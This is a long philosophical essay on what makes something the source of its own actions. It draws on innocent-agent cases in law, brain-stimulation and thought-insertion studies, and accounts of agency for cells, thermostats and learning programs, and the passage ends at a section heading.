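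The child who gave George the laudanum was less of a conduit than Stephens would have been if she had obeyed, because Michael had given the child no instructions. Michael's wish came true in a way she hadn't planned, as did the wish of the nephew who accidentally ran over his uncle. But unlike the nephew, Michael had already put the poison into the household in order to kill George, and it killed him. So it is reasonable to say that she caused his death and to blame her for it, even though she didn't give him the dose.

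The case also makes it awkward to use Deery and Nahmias's test of causal source to assign blame. Michael's link to the death was fragile, since George might have lived if the poison had been on a higher shelf. The child's act of giving him the poison would have killed him in a far wider range of circumstances. By that measure the child is closer to being the source of the death, yet only Michael deserves blame.

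### What the innocent agent does

The two people's acts are easier to separate in a much earlier case, *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573). A man who wanted to kill his wife gave her a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she gave it to their daughter, who ate it and died. The court found him guilty of murdering the daughter, although he had not meant her to eat it, and found his wife innocent.

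His wife plainly acted. She decided to give her daughter the apple and handed it to her. On Davidson's view, she even poisoned her daughter, though not intentionally. But a person can poison someone without being to blame. The court could acquit her without denying that she acted, because she didn't know the apple was poisoned.

The court also considered a man who commands someone to kill, then repents and tells him not to. If the other man kills anyway, the man who gave the command is not even an accessory, meaning someone guilty of helping with or encouraging another person's crime. The court assumed that he would be an accessory if he hadn't repented, and that the killer would be guilty too. But if the killer is innocent because he has no idea what he is doing, the person who directed him is himself the murderer.

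A hired killer and a nurse who is tricked into giving poison both carry out a killing that someone else deliberately set in motion. Under the no-controller reading of the origination condition, they would have the same status. The law treats them differently because of what they know. The hired killer understands that he is killing for money, so the decision to kill is his own, whoever suggested it, while the nurse believes the poison is medicine and has decided only to give medicine.

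Legally, an innocent agent's act is the defendant's act. This is useful for deciding whom to punish, but it can't be literally true of every act. We can transfer blame for a result from one person to another much more easily than we can transfer the act itself. Suppose a man tricks a woman into marrying someone who, unknown to her, already has a wife. He may have brought about an invalid marriage, but he hasn't married anyone. Similarly, if he uses a forged letter to persuade a friend to drive to Bristol, the friend is the one who drives.

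Cases involving children show especially clearly that a person can be someone else's instrument and still be an agent. Suppose an adult promises a six-year-old sweets for climbing through a small window and fetching a watch. The boy chooses where to put his feet, searches the drawers and goes back for the watch if he drops it. He may even know that it belongs to someone else. The law excuses him because he is too young, although he has done nearly everything the theft required. If the adult instead throws him through the window to break it, the boy is still an instrument but not an agent, because he does nothing, like a man carried off by the wind.

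The control condition therefore needs to apply to particular things a person does. Saunders's wife could have corrected any problem with the gift that she knew about. If the apple had been too big, she could have cut it up, and if her daughter had begun to choke, she could have taken it away. She couldn't correct for the poison because she didn't know about it. She controlled the giving of the apple but not the poisoning, though they were the same event. If she had tasted something bitter and still handed the apple over, the court would have found her role harder to judge.

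## Movements and thoughts produced from outside the subject

Saunders's wife gave her daughter the apple herself, although her husband had poisoned it. A surgeon with an electrode can intervene inside a person, making her limb move or giving her the wish to move it.

### Penfield's patients

Between 1928 and 1947, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleagues stimulated the brains of more than 400 patients during operations for epilepsy. The surface of the brain has no pain receptors, so the patients needed only a local anaesthetic and could talk throughout. W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* explains that Penfield was looking for spots where the current brought on a patient's aura, the sensation that warns of a seizure, because he believed they marked the diseased tissue. He also stimulated a good deal of healthy brain tissue, which sometimes made a limb move.

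One patient said that "those fingers and my thumb gave a jump", which is how people describe something that happens to them. In his 1975 book *The Mystery of the Mind*, Penfield recalled that when he asked patients about a hand he had moved, they always answered, "I didn't do that. You did."

The patients were right that they hadn't made the movement. None of their wishes or decisions led to it, so it fails the nearest-cause reading of the origination condition. They weren't guiding it either, so it fails the control condition. Penfield moved the hand, as a man moves a stone with a staff. But he was exploring the brain and may not have known what would move until it did. If nobody had decided that those fingers should move, the patient wasn't a conduit for anyone's decision.

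The patient was still an agent, since he was answering questions at the time. Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* separates whether a behaviour is an action from whether the subject can act at all. A magnetic pulse to the brain can make a woman's hand go up without her raising it, but this doesn't show that she can't raise it herself.

Electrodes can produce experiences as well as movements. Penfield (1963) describes how stimulating the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, made patients relive events from their past, including some that had nothing to do with their seizures. Such a thought begins partly in the patient, whose life supplies its content, and partly outside, because the surgeon makes it come to mind at that moment.

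### Intentions produced by an electrode

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) report in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* that an electrode can also produce an intention to move. They studied seven patients who were awake during operations to remove brain tumours. In three patients they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. In the other four they stimulated the premotor cortex, which is further forward and helps to prepare movements.

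Stimulating the right parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move a limb on the left side of the body, and stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips and talk. They did not move in either case. Discover quotes a 76-year-old man who, when asked if he had moved, said, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) reports that these patients all spoke of "will", "desire" or "wanting to" without prompting. When the current was stronger, they believed they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. "I moved my mouth," one said. "I talked. What did I say?"

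Premotor stimulation, by contrast, made the patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved. One man bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, and when the surgeons asked if he had felt anything, he said no. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* reports an experiment in which patients performed a hand task while surgeons stimulated either the premotor cortex or an area that processes touch. The hand stopped in both cases, but with premotor stimulation the patients didn't realise that it had.

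The premotor movements fail the origination condition for the same reason as the movements Penfield produced. If the patients meant that they themselves had done nothing, they were right, even though they were wrong about what their bodies had done.

On the nearest-cause reading, the man's desire to roll his tongue did not begin in him, because its immediate cause was a current rather than a state of his mind. But if he had rolled his tongue because he wanted to, that would have been his action, like the walk of the woman with the planted decision. Similarly, people don't choose to become hungry, but they are acting when they eat because they are hungry. An origination condition that applied to every desire behind an action would therefore be too strict.

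The strong parietal current also shows that people can feel they have acted when they haven't. The evidence comes from only three patients, and *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* suggests that the stronger current probably activated other areas connected to the parietal cortex. It is therefore uncertain where in the brain the feeling arises, but the muscle recordings leave little doubt that it was mistaken.

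Other patients have felt urges that seemed foreign to them. *Neural correlates of intention*, by Gilron, Simon and Mukamel, describes a 1991 study in which Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area of 13 epilepsy patients. This area helps to prepare movements that people start for themselves. Some patients felt an urge to move without visibly moving. When one patient felt an urge to lift the right elbow, a stronger current made the right arm move. A 1994 study of 15 patients also found such urges. Yong says that Fried's patients experienced the urges as irrepressible and as going beyond their own will, whereas Desmurget's patients felt that they simply wanted to move. An electrode caused the urges in both groups, so they came from outside whether or not they felt foreign.

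People can also disown purposeful movements that their own brains have produced. In anarchic hand syndrome, which often follows damage to the parietal lobe or the inner surface of the frontal lobe, a hand performs purposeful actions that the patient denies intending. Patients often try to stop it with the other hand. Nobody else intends what the hand does, so its movements satisfy the no-controller reading of the origination condition. Something in the patient's brain guides the hand to its target, but the patient doesn't guide it, just as people don't guide the widening of their own pupils.

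### Thoughts that seem to be someone else's

Some people with schizophrenia report thought insertion, which Patel, in *Thought Insertion without Thought*, defines as the delusion that someone else's thoughts have entered one's own mind. For example, a man might be aware of the thought that the garden needs watering, but insist that his neighbour is thinking it in his head. He doesn't mean that his neighbour has persuaded him, or that the thought is unusual for him.

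Philosophers often explain such reports by distinguishing ownership of a thought from authorship. The man owns the thought because it occurs in his mind, but he denies that he produced it. Lane and Liang's *Self-Consciousness and Immunity* (2011) describes a dispute in which this distinction matters. Sydney Shoemaker had argued that if someone knows by introspection that there is pain, he can't be wrong about whose pain it is. John Campbell suggested that thought insertion might be a counterexample to the general principle behind this. Shaun Gallagher and Annalisa Coliva replied that the thought is in the patient's stream of consciousness, so it is his whatever he says about it.

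Lane and Liang argue that people can also have a mental state without representing it as their own. Their evidence includes the case of F.B., a woman with a brain lesion who believed that her left hand belonged to her niece. An examiner blindfolded her, told her he would touch her left hand, and did so, but she felt nothing. When he said he would touch her niece's hand and then touched the same hand, she felt it. In 36 trials he announced a touch but did not make one, and she never reported feeling one, so she wasn't just agreeing with him. A defender of Shoemaker could reply that F.B. was wrong about whose hand it was but not about who felt the touch.

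Whatever we say about F.B., owning a thought is not enough to make someone its source. The origination condition requires something closer to authorship. A song stuck in someone's head is in her mind, but she may have had no part in putting it there.

Psychologists disagree about why a person would disown a thought. One theory draws on how people recognise their own movements. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the movement will feel like, and if the prediction matches what happens, the person feels that he made the movement. Irwin Feinberg proposed in 1978 that thinking might work the same way, so that a fault in this mechanism could make a thought seem foreign. Seli mentions Campbell's objection that, to check whether a thought was the intended one, the mechanism would have to be sensitive to what the thought means, not just to something like the feeling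 of a moving arm. Another suggestion is that some patients' thoughts don't follow from what they were thinking before, which makes those thoughts hard to recognise as their own. Patel doubts that inserted thoughts exist and argues that patients only simulate having them.

Body perception may also play a part. Serino (2021) describes experiments in which a robotic device gave people conflicting signals about their movements and what they could feel. The participants became worse at distinguishing their own thoughts from another person's, and some felt that someone else was present.

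A patient who says a neighbour put a thought into his head feels like a conduit but isn't one, because as far as anyone knows, no neighbour has ever done this. He might still be right that he didn't think the thought up, if it came from something like the freak discharge that sent a woman out for milk. His mistake would then be assuming that somebody else must have thought it up.

### A machine that seemed to insert numbers

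*Simulated thought insertion* (Olson, Landry and colleagues, 2016) produced a mild version of this experience in healthy people. The researchers told 60 participants that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts. The scanner was a mock one, the kind laboratories use to rehearse experiments, but participants first went through a realistic safety screening and calibration.

The Psychologist's *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted thoughts* (2016) explains the procedure. In the "mind reading" task, a participant lay in the machine and silently thought of a two-digit number. A researcher appeared to write down the machine's guess, asked for the number, and showed that they matched. In the "mind influencing" task, he appeared to write down a number before the machine supposedly transmitted it to the participant, and the participant's number again matched.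 The researcher used a magician's trick, probably writing the number with a piece of pencil lead hidden on his thumb after the participant said it aloud.

The participants chose freely in both tasks, but when they thought the machine was influencing them, they felt less control over their choices and took longer to make them. The same thing happened in a second study, in which the researchers interviewed participants afterwards. Some said that a number had "popped in" or that they had felt "some kind of force". One described a voice dragging them away from a number they already had in mind.

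The longer delay suggests that the story about the machine affected more than how participants described their choices. Someone who expects a number to arrive may wait for it instead of picking one, so the choice may really have been more passive, though it was still the participant's and not the machine's. The researchers excluded a few people who doubted that the scanner could influence them, so the results apply to people who believed the story.

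People also sometimes feel that they control an outcome when they don't. *The apparent action causation* studies how this feeling arises, using a magician's forcing technique that secretly fixes the outcome.

### Someone else's hands

Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, in *Vicarious Agency* (2004), tested whether people could feel some control over movements they knew another person was making. A participant stood in front of a mirror in a smock, with her own arms hidden at her sides. A helper stood behind her and put his arms through the sleeves, so that his gloved hands appeared where hers would normally be. He then followed recorded instructions, such as to wave with the right hand or give the OK sign. Some participants heard the instructions through headphones and some didn't. Afterwards they rated how much control they had felt over the arms and how far they had consciously willed the movements,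 from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

Wegner had argued that people feel they have caused an action when a thought about it comes just before it and fits it, and the action has no other obvious cause. In an earlier study that Seli describes, two people moved a cursor together around a screen showing about 50 objects. One was secretly working with the researchers and forced some of the stops. The other rated these stops as more intended if she had heard the object's name shortly before the cursor stopped on it. The mirror experiments tested whether a well-timed thought would have a similar effect even when the movements were plainly someone else's.

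The first experiment had 33 participants, the second had 137 and the third had 123. The table gives their average ratings for control and will combined.

| What participants heard or did | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard nothing | 2.05 | 1.74 | 1.82 |
| Heard each instruction when the helper did | 3.00 | 2.46 | 2.02 |
| Heard the wrong instructions | | 1.77 | |
| Heard each instruction three seconds early | | | 2.55 |
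| Heard each instruction three seconds late | | | 1.71 |
| Heard it with the helper and made small matching movements | | | 2.87 |
| Heard it with the helper and tapped their legs | | | 2.32 |

Hearing what the hands were about to do slightly increased the feeling of control. In the third experiment, people who simply heard the instructions when the helper did gave almost the same ratings as people who heard nothing. The difference became clear when Wegner and colleagues combined all four groups that had heard the right instructions in time. Making small movements of their own strengthened people's feeling of control but doesn't seem to have been necessary, since the people who tapped their legs also gave fairly high ratings.

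In the first experiment, hearing the instructions did not significantly change how strongly participants felt that the arms were their own. A person can therefore feel more control over a movement without a clear change in their feeling of owning the limb, much as authorship of a thought can be separate from ownership of it.

In the second experiment, the helper also snapped a rubber band against his own wrist before and after the movements, while the researchers measured the participants' skin responses. All three groups reacted to the first snap, but only those who had heard the right instructions reacted as strongly to the second. This might be a sign of sympathy with the hands, but the strength of people's reactions was almost unrelated to how much control they said they felt.

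Participants in experiments like these may be trying to help the researchers. *How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* found that people's responsiveness to imaginative suggestion explained much of the variation in some effects that depend on belief, such as a tingling scalp, but not in classic visual illusions. If participants in the mirror experiments or the mock scanner only said what the researchers wanted to hear, we learn little about how they felt. But if wanting to help changed how much control they felt, we have another reason not to rely on that feeling.

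The average rating never went above 3 out of 7, so most participants presumably knew they weren't controlling the arms. Feeling that we are the source of a movement is usually good evidence that we are, because a thought about waving normally comes before a wave that it helps to cause. But the feeling depends on cues that can mislead us. Desmurget's patients felt that a desire produced by an electrode was their own. Olson's participants credited something else with what they had done themselves, as did the facilitators who attributed their own answers to their clients. A controller who supplied the right cues could make a person feel like the source of anything he made her do.

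### Strawson's objection

Even if we can't rely on feeling to identify the source of a thought, we might still require that an agent's thoughts really originate in the agent. Galen Strawson's view that most thoughts are not actions is a more serious problem for this requirement, because it implies that ordinary people don't meet it either.

Strawson compares setting one's mind to a question with throwing a dart. The throw is an action, but the dart's entering the board is not. He calls thinking "ballistic" because once it has begun, it runs largely without the will. Much of it doesn't need a deliberate start, as when he wants coffee and finds himself wondering where the filter papers are.

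Some thoughts occur without our permission. In an experiment reported by PsyPost, Ezequiel Morsella and colleagues showed people 52 simple drawings of things such as a fox or a bicycle, and told them not to say the word in their heads or count its letters. On average, 73 per cent said a word to themselves anyway, and 33 per cent counted its letters. But this supports only the easier part of Strawson's claim, because a word that comes to mind against instructions is very different from the answer to a problem someone has spent an hour working on.

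In reply, Seli accepts Strawson's report that his own thinking feels passive, but suggests that Strawson's beliefs about thinking may have caused the feeling. If so, the feeling can't independently support those beliefs. There is some evidence that beliefs can weaken the feeling of control. When people press a button that produces a tone, they tend to judge the press and the tone to be closer together in time than they are, which psychologists treat as an indirect sign that they feel in control. In a 2014 study, this effect was weaker in people who had just read essays arguing against free will. But the study concerned bodily movements, so it shows only that something similar might happen in thinking.

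Seli then asks what Strawson means when he says that we don't intentionally control the results of our thinking. He considers several possibilities:

- The intention only describes the result. Seli replies that it also helps to cause the result, because someone who sets out to imagine a pink elephant usually imagines one for that reason.
- The intention isn't enough to produce one particular thought. Seli replies that if it sets off a process that is enough to produce that thought, then the intention is enough too.
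- The thinker doesn't know exactly what the result will be. Seli replies that if she already knew that 288 divided by 12 was 24, she would have no need to work it out.
- The thinker produces the result only indirectly. Seli replies that people raise their arms indirectly too, by way of nerves and muscles, yet raising an arm is a standard example of an action.

The reply about not knowing the result is convincing, but the reply about producing a particular thought is not. Seli compares thinking to turning on a washing machine, which he says is enough to cause the exact way the clothes tumble. That may be true, but the person who turns on the machine doesn't control how the clothes tumble.

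Seli takes Strawson's main argument to be the point about indirect control. He answers that we can treat the results of deliberate thinking as non-basic actions, which are things people do by doing something else. He adds that even volitions have causes, such as beliefs and desires, so Strawson can't easily claim that we control volitions more directly. Seli's reply shows that an action can be indirect, but not every intended result is an action. For example, a gardener who plants a tree does not do the tree's growing.

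### What an agent's thoughts need

A person can correct a calculation while doing it, but can't correct a dart once it is in the air. One of Seli's examples is dividing 1,216 by 8. If 162 comes to mind, the thinker can multiply it by 8, find that the result is 1,296, not 1,216, and try again until she reaches 152. She is still guiding the calculation, even though she didn't choose for 162 to occur to her.

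A weaker requirement therefore survives Strawson's objection. An agent doesn't have to produce each of its thoughts by its own act, but it must be able to keep its thinking on a question and to revise or drop a thought that turns out to be wrong. This is the control condition, applied to thinking as it was in Plum's case. A thought can come from anywhere, as long as the subject can assess it and act on that assessment.

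Strawson could accept most of this. He says that thoughts are just as much our own even though consciousness doesn't directly produce them, and he allows that people actively tune and "shepherd" their thinking. He might object that noticing a mistake also simply happens. But guidance can include things that merely happen to a person, provided they affect what he does next. A driver doesn't choose to notice that his car is drifting, but he still guides it when he turns the wheel.

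Under this requirement, the man who wanted to roll his tongue was still an agent if he could decide whether to do it. A man with an inserted thought is also an agent if he can consider whether the garden really needs water. Plum is not an agent in the version where neuroscientists supply his every thought, because they would supply his doubts and corrections too.

They could also make him feel he had checked his reasoning carefully, just as Desmurget's patients felt they had moved. A better way to find out whether someone can correct her own thinking would be to slip a wrong figure into her sum and see what she does with it.

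## Living cells, thermostats and programmed computers

A person who finds and replaces a wrong figure in her sum is correcting her own thinking, whereas a computer does this only because somebody organised it to do so. Longinotti (2018) argues in *Agency, Qualia and Life* that this difference rules out any computer being an agent, however clever it is.

### A tool of its designer

Longinotti's argument runs roughly like this:

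1. An agent moves itself to reach a goal, and it starts and controls the movement.
2. How a system moves depends on what it consists of and how its parts are organised.
3. The same program can run on many kinds of material, and the same material can run any number of programs. So a computer's organisation determines which operations it performs, and its material does not determine its organisation.
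4. The organisation must therefore come from outside, so a computer is "a tool of its designer" and not an agent.
5. An agent has to organise itself, through forces that belong to its own components. These forces are chemical bonds.
6. An agent acts because it lacks something, and a successful action returns it to its earlier state. Living matter is the substance that both organises itself and keeps itself in a certain state.
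7. So only living matter can be an agent.

Thirst illustrates the sixth step. A man who is short of water feels thirsty and drinks, and the feeling that made him drink goes away. Like a cell, a refrigerator uses energy to keep something in a steady state, but it preserves food rather than itself. Longinotti doesn't count everything a living thing does as an action. He thinks a moth that flies into a flame is moving by reflex, because a reflex continues to completion regardless of its effect on what triggered it.

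The third step is true of computers, but something similar is true of living things. The four chemical units of DNA can be strung together in any order, and their order helps determine whether a cell belongs to a beetle or a sunflower. A child who learns Portuguese could have learned Korean with the same kinds of brain cells. If a thing's organisation isn't its own whenever its material could have been organised differently, much of our organisation isn't our own either.

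The fourth step is also doubtful. The wood in a chair could have become a table, but the chair still has its shape, and that shape explains why it stands up. Similarly, a program that someone has loaded into a computer is part of how that computer works, even though the computer could have run a different one.

Longinotti treats whether a thing's material fixes its organisation and whether somebody else organised it as the same question, but the answers can differ. If a cosmic accident assembled a chess computer, like the accidental version of Block's conversation machine, its material would still not fix its program, but it would have no designer whose tool it could be. Longinotti would presumably still deny that it was an agent, so having a designer can't be his whole reason for denying that chess computers are agents.

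### Upbringing and machine learning

Other people deliberately shape human beings too, but as Block said, a child's intelligence is still her own. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* makes the same point about language and other skills, which we learn from others but can use for our own purposes. It adds that nobody designed our bodies, whereas people design and build present-day machines to carry out their own purposes.

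To see whether that difference matters, suppose a chemist follows a plan to build a bacterium molecule by molecule. It is exactly like a natural one, and it feeds, repairs itself and swims. It would be odd to say that only the natural bacterium moves itself. If Longinotti agrees, he accepts that something can have a designer and still be the source of its behaviour, so his argument must depend on the cell's ability to maintain itself. If he disagrees, he has to say that Ernie, whose zygote the goddess Diana assembled, isn't the source of his behaviour either.

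*Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* suggests that it is better to look at what controls a thing's behaviour. The philosopher H. H. Price had imagined an oak whose rustling leaves formed intelligible words that told him things he didn't know. If we followed wires from the tree to a retired Disneyland engineer at a control panel, we would conclude that the intelligence was his. But if botanists found that the tree could perceive and remember things, and that a control centre inside it made its branches move as it had announced they would, we would have reason to think the tree itself was intelligent. A complete physical explanation of the tree would support this conclusion by showing that no hidden operator was needed.

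The botanists would be looking for whatever controls the leaves now. They could find it without knowing whether the tree had evolved or somebody had built it.

Machine learning makes it still harder to infer that a computer is only its designer's tool. Suppose programmers write a procedure that has a program play a board game millions of times and adjusts the program's internal numbers after each game to make winning moves more likely. Nobody chooses the final numbers, and the program may make a move that none of the programmers would have thought of. Unlike the programmers of Block's machine, they had no thought about that move for the program to transmit.

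Longinotti could reply that people still chose the goal of winning and the procedure for reaching it. But parents also choose what to praise in their children, and trainers teach a guide dog by rewarding it, yet the dog is still the one that stops at the kerb. Longinotti could also reply that the learned numbers can be copied onto quite different hardware, so the material still doesn't determine the organisation. That is true, but it has nothing to do with who did the organising. These points don't show that a program that has learned to play is an agent, only that we need some other reason to deny it.

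### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

One well-known attempt to say what an agent needs comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, who thought that researchers were using the idea too loosely. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) lists their three conditions:

- Individuality: the system must define itself as an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
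- Interactional asymmetry: it must be an active source of what it does in its environment.
- Normativity: it must regulate this activity according to certain norms.

The first condition requires the system to mark its own boundary. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) explains that if an outside agent marked it, something would have to mark that agent's boundary too, and so on without end.

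An agent and its environment affect each other, since sunlight, food and cold affect every organism. The asymmetry lies in which of them changes the relation between the two. Longinotti quotes the original paper's remark that an agent is "not merely a passive sufferer of the effects of external forces". A bacterium that swims to a patch of sugar changes its own surroundings, whereas one carried there by a current does nothing to cause the change.

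This is close to the origination condition but doesn't mention other beings. A current and a scientist with tweezers both move the bacterium from outside, so neither case meets the asymmetry condition, and it makes no difference that only the scientist intended the result.

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three conditions, according to *Transforming Agency* (2024). It builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water. It drives its own movement, alternating straight runs with random tumbles, and its runs are longer where there is more sugar. It also has norms in a modest sense, because it can survive in some places and not in others. The cell produces the swimming that helps keep it alive.

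A thermostat has a much weaker claim to agency. It can turn on the heating, so it has some claim to be a source of activity. But a factory made its case and circuits, and it can't repair either. The householder chooses its target temperature, and a cold room doesn't harm it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses different conditions but also denies that a thermostat is an agent. It calls the thermostat a delegated system because the device only compares the temperature with its target and doesn't assess how much the difference matters in the situation.

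The condition about norms could mean that nobody else gave the system its norms, or that the system depends on meeting them. The chemist's bacterium is a useful test because its maker may have chosen everything about it, but it will still starve without sugar like any other bacterium. The second meaning seems better. It also explains what the thermostat lacks, since the thermostat doesn't depend on reaching its target temperature, and wouldn't even if the target had been set by accident.

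We could give a thermostat something at stake by building one whose circuits fail below ten degrees, so that it keeps itself working by keeping the room warm. It still wouldn't make or maintain its own parts, so it wouldn't meet the condition about individuality. But nothing rules out a machine that did, and Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the three conditions don't mention being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that a machine could be an agent, which Longinotti's argument excludes.

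Human beings also do many things that have little to do with staying alive, and a few that are likely to kill them. *Transforming Agency* answers that agency can be based in mental life as well as in metabolism. A person is also a network of habits that sustain one another, and she can act to preserve that identity. A violinist who practises through dinner violates a biological norm but follows one that belongs to her life as a violinist. This extension is sensible but makes the norms much harder to identify than a bacterium's needs, which we can learn by seeing what kills it. People can disagree about which habits make someone who she is.

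### Changing what an action does

Another approach is to test for agency by experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

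The paper's main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p*. The cheese is on the right with probability *q*. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), because it may either go right and find the cheese there or slip left and find it there. The table starts with the paper's values, then changes *q*, *p*, and both together.

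| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The mouse passes the test if it switches sides as the table recommends once it has had a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish its goal from its means. If the mouse is now given the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, it no longer has any reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

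A thermostat alone is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it can't adapt to a change in what its actions do. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about programs that learn by trial and error. Once training is over and the policy is frozen, the program usually can't adapt to such a change, although more training would have produced a different policy. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

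The thermostat also shows that the test in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* is stricter than a minimal version of the control condition. A working thermostat corrects the temperature as it goes, keeping the heating on for longer if someone opens a window. The paper gives it partial credit for this feedback, but the thermostat can't correct the rule that links a cold room to switching on the heater.

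The test may be too strict for very simple organisms. If someone replaced the sugar with a poison that a bacterium couldn't tell from sugar, the bacterium would presumably swim towards the poison and die. Over many generations, natural selection might produce bacteria that swam away. So the individual bacterium looks much like the thermostat on this test, though Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions separate them clearly.

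Counting the process that created something as part of the agent is also awkward. In a comment on the researchers' summary of their paper, *Discovering Agents*, a reader objects that most people think of agents as physical objects, and that a thermostat plus its history is a strange kind of object. It seems more natural to say that the designers were agents when they designed the thermostat and that their goal now takes effect through it, which would make the thermostat a conduit.

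### The puppeteer and the marionette

Kenton and colleagues write that people can be agents in some situations and "manipulable like tools in others", though they don't apply their test to a puppet. Suppose a puppeteer makes a marionette ring a bell on its right. The variables are which string she pulls, which way the marionette's hand swings, and whether the bell rings.

If someone moves the bell to the left and tells the puppeteer, she will pull the other string, and the marionette's hand will swing left. Kenton and colleagues' method tests whether the marionette has adapted too by using interventions, which change one thing at a time. If we move the bell but keep the puppeteer pulling the same string, the hand swings right and misses. The marionette fails the test because it still responds to the strings in the same way, while the puppeteer passes because she changes which string she pulls.

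The same comparison applies to the man with the device. If he causes a woman's every movement, he is like the puppeteer and she is like the marionette. But if he only plants her decision to buy milk, she will take a different street when we tell her that the shop has moved, even if his setting stays the same. She therefore passes the test for the walk. He passes too, because he would have planted a different decision if this one would not have got him any milk. Two people can therefore both be agents in bringing about the same result, which the no-controller reading of the origination condition doesn't allow.

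However, the method can fail to separate two agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues describe a robot that helps a person get what she wants and learns what that is by watching her. The method labels the person and the robot as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake to fix in later work. It might also label a controller and a woman as one agent if both wanted milk in the house.

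### Choosing a frame

The result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on which variables we include. Their example has three: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three included, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If we leave out the readings instead, the blueprint is again the decision, but the goal is to produce that kind of thermometer.

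We can do the same with the marionette by leaving the puppeteer and her strings out of the model. Moving the bell then changes how the hand swings, and nothing else in the model explains the change, so the procedure would label the marionette's movement a decision.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude from examples like the thermometer that a system is the source of its actions only relative to a frame. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' account but divide it into four conditions. The system has a boundary, is the source of its own action, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. A reference frame is a set of four choices that let us decide whether the system meets the conditions:

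- a boundary between what is inside the agent and what is outside it
- a reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system causes its own action
- a principle for deciding whether it is pursuing a goal in a meaningful sense
- a choice of which changes in its behaviour count as adapting

Abel and colleagues take an example of a boundary choice from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, which we can illustrate with a small robot that learns whether to turn left or right at a junction. The first layers of its program turn the camera image into simple features, and the last layers use them to score the two turns. Occasionally, a random-number generator makes the robot take the lower-scoring turn so that it keeps exploring. If we draw the boundary around the whole program, a random turn starts inside the agent. If we draw it around only the last layers, the random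 number comes from the environment and overrides the agent's choice. The robot makes the same turn either way, but the agent is the source of the turn only if we use the first boundary.

Abel and colleagues accept that it is natural to reply that we have picked out two different agents, not described one agent in two ways. But they argue that the other three conditions depend on a frame even after we have fixed the boundary. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Similarly, a program that follows a fixed rule adapts if every change in its output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

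One objection is that agency then seems to depend on how we describe a system, if a marionette can become an agent when we leave the puppeteer out of the diagram. *A Matter of Time* (2026) raises a related worry about theories that attribute agency to any system that an observer can see tending towards some state. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all behave in stable ways, but the norms behind their persistence have different origins, and such theories don't distinguish between these origins.

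Abel and colleagues offer only a partial answer. They call the choices in a frame arbitrary but suggest, following Dennett, that we might select frames by how well they predict or explain what a system does. This would resolve the marionette case, because a model that leaves out the puppeteer can't explain why the marionette's hand stops when she sneezes, or why it drops when someone cuts the strings. They leave it to later work to compare principles for selecting frames and to define a frame precisely.

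Something can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger asleep on a train is still relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and nobody thinks either fact is up to her. But physicists have exact rules for converting between frames, and there are no such rules for agency yet. Abel and colleagues also claim less than their title suggests. They say that the source of action varies with the frame in some cases, and that boundaries, goals and adaptation vary in many or nearly all. These claims don't imply that a reasonable change of frame would turn a cat into a non-agent.

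Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to define its own boundary, as a cell does by making its membrane. Abel and colleagues require only that the system have a boundary, which an observer may choose. Their condition is easy to apply to robots and thermostats, but it drops the requirement that was supposed to make the observer's choice unnecessary.

Kenton and colleagues' test is more definite because an experiment settles the answer once we have chosen the variables. But *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the method needs separate variables for the rules that link other variables, such as the mouse's policy, and that nobody has defined which variables count as rules of this kind. The same causal model can contain an agent or not, depending on whether someone writes it with these variables. So the test is best at comparing things within one model, such as the puppeteer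 and her marionette, where we have good reasons to include both.

### How much of the control is inside

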